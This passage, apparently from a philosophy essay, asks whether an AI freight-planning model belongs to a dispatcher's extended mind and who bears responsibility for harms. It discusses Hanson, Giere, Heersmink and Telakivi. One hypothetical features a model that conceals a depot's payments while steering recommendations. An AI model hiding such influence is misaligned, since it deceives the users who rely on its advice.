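The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson (2008) argues in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* that responsibility can belong to a whole made up of people and things. His argument treats moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. Giere (2008) replies in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* that an object can be causally necessary for an outcome without being morally responsible for it.

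Hanson (2009) makes a second attempt in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, now accepting that responsibility requires freedom of action and awareness of the consequences, which only people have. But responsibility also requires that the deed takes place. Suppose one murderer lures a victim into the street and another runs the victim down with a car. Without the car, this killing would not have happened, and nobody could be responsible for it. Hanson concludes that responsibility lies with the two murderers and the car together, although the car has none of its own.

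Hanson answers the objection that nobody punishes cars by arguing that courts settle guilt before they consider a penalty, so being open to punishment can't be what makes something responsible. Some penalties also seem to target a combination. Suspending a reckless driver's licence separates the driver from the car. Similarly, the freight company could stop one dispatcher from using the model without dismissing the dispatcher or withdrawing the model from everyone else.

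Hanson also argues that joint responsibility explains why a woman has more responsibility when she drives a car than when she rides a bicycle, and vastly more if she becomes president and can order a nuclear attack. She is the same person throughout, so on Hanson's view the difference must lie in the larger agencies she belongs to. But a simpler explanation is that she can do more harm with a car than with a bicycle. Giere's reply also applies to the murder example. The killing required a road as well as a car, and few people would say that the road shares the guilt. Hanson sets aside factors that are constant or make little difference, such as gravity, but a constant factor can be as necessary as any other.

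Hanson's argument about machines that learn is more relevant to AI advisers. When two people use a rope to pull a child out of a well, it is easy to say what the rope and each rescuer did. But if people make a decision with computers that keep changing through learning, it may be impossible to say what each contributed. Hanson's example is adding machine learning to Eurotransplant, a computerised system that ranks patients for donated organs. Hanson thinks the only option in such cases is to hold the whole responsible. This difficulty is real, but it is also a reason to keep better records. A log of what the dispatcher typed would show who left out the second driver's hours, even if nobody could explain how the model arrived at its plan.

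In *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, Heersmink (2016) takes a position between Hanson's and Giere's. Heersmink holds that Otto and his notebook form an extended agent, but that only Otto can be responsible for what it does, because a notebook can't suffer a penalty or respond to a threat. Heersmink gives the example of Apple's maps, which in 2012 directed drivers heading for an airport in Alaska onto a taxiway. Apple removed the executive in charge of the software. Heersmink thinks the drivers should also have been somewhat sceptical, so the blame falls only on people, both those responsible for the software and those using it.

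The boundary of the mind can still affect how much blame each of those people gets. In an example from Clowes and colleagues, a recruitment consultant called Janet relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate. If the system is only a tool, attention falls on its developer, but if it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions came from her own thinking and she seems to be responsible for them. By the same reasoning, a dispatcher whose mind includes the freight model would have to answer for recommendations that a depot's owner had paid for. Hernández-Orallo and Vold also think that extended people would remain responsible, and they note that software licences usually put responsibility on the user already. Suppliers would have a reason to favour this version of the extended mind thesis, since it shifts responsibility to users.

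Telakivi and colleagues offer a way to avoid that result. They count someone as a moral agent if the person can make free choices, deliberate about what to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on that deliberation. A device can add or remove any of these abilities. For example, Riku can't tell when he has upset people until he gets a helmet that recognises emotions. He can then take other people's feelings into account, and becomes responsible for his behaviour in situations where he wasn't before. Jari buys a memory enhancer that sometimes gives him vivid memories of things that never happened. He bases moral decisions on them, and can no longer deliberate properly.

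Telakivi and colleagues would say that Riku and his helmet together are a moral agent, but that Jari is a moral agent whom a device is obstructing. They draw the boundary differently even though both men are coupled to their devices. They argue that what makes up a cognitive system and what makes up an agent are separate questions, and that whatever gives someone the abilities of a moral agent belongs to that agent. A freight model that prompts the dispatcher to check driving hours would then be part of the agent, like Riku's helmet, while one that conceals a depot's payments would be an obstruction, like Jari's device.

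These verdicts are sensible, but Telakivi and colleagues reach them by first working out whether the device supports or undermines responsible action, and then drawing the boundary to match. The boundary therefore can't be used as independent evidence of who is responsible.

The best defence against the charge of blurring is that several parties can each be fully responsible for the same act, as both murderers are in Hanson's example. *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy* (2010) asks whether extended entities might bear responsibility "in addition to or in place of" individuals. If the pair's responsibility is additional, the dispatcher still has to check the driver's hours and the supplier still has to disclose payments from depots. If it replaces theirs, a tired driver may crash and no individual will have to answer for it.

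### Does the boundary matter for safety?

Someone could accept all of this and conclude that the whole question is idle. This deflationary objection starts from how harm comes about. For each plan that the model might recommend, the expected harm depends on three quantities:

P(the model recommends the plan) × P(the dispatcher carries it out, given the recommendation) × the harm it would do

The total expected harm from the model's advice is the sum of the results for all the plans. That calculation doesn't include where the dispatcher's mind ends, and proving that the model was part of the dispatcher's mind wouldn't change any truck's route. Two investigators who disagreed about the extended mind could examine the same accident, find the same missing record and recommend the same change to the load board. According to this objection, safety researchers should study the causes of harm and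 leave the question of where the mind ends to philosophers.

Some philosophers who work on these cases partly agree. Telakivi and colleagues, citing Clowes and colleagues, accept that the biggest open questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation are the same whether an AI extender is part of the mind or an outside cause.

The boundary could still change the answers that people give to some of those questions.

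| | If the model is part of the dispatcher's mind | If the model is a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for a biased choice | Shifts towards the dispatcher | Shifts towards the supplier |
| Changing or removing the model without permission | Resembles interfering with a person | Resembles damaging property or breaking a contract |
| The natural unit to test | The dispatcher with the model | The model by itself, at least to begin with |

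It could not change any of the following:

- what the model's training has led it to favour
- how often it is wrong, and how many people receive the same wrong answer
- the supplier's ability to alter or withdraw it
- whether the dispatcher looks up the driver's hours
- how many hours the driver has left.

Of the three things that could change, the moral weight of interference depends most on the boundary, and the unit of testing depends on it least, because a company can test the pair for purely practical reasons. Clark and Chalmers wrote in 1998 that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes matter as much as interfering with the person. A supplier would find this principle hard to follow because it would have to know which customers had made the model part of their minds. Clowes and colleagues point out that finding out could require the kind of surveillance the principle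 is supposed to prevent.

Views about the boundary can also affect the expected harm indirectly. If courts considered a model part of a dispatcher's mind and therefore blamed the dispatcher for its biases, suppliers would have less reason to remove those biases, and bad recommendations might become more common. This would be so even if the courts were mistaken about the dispatcher's mind. The deflationary objection is therefore right that we can estimate the risk from a given model in a given office without locating the edge of the dispatcher's mind. But it is wrong if it means that the dispute has no practical consequences, because beliefs about the boundary can influence which models suppliers build and who is held responsible for them.
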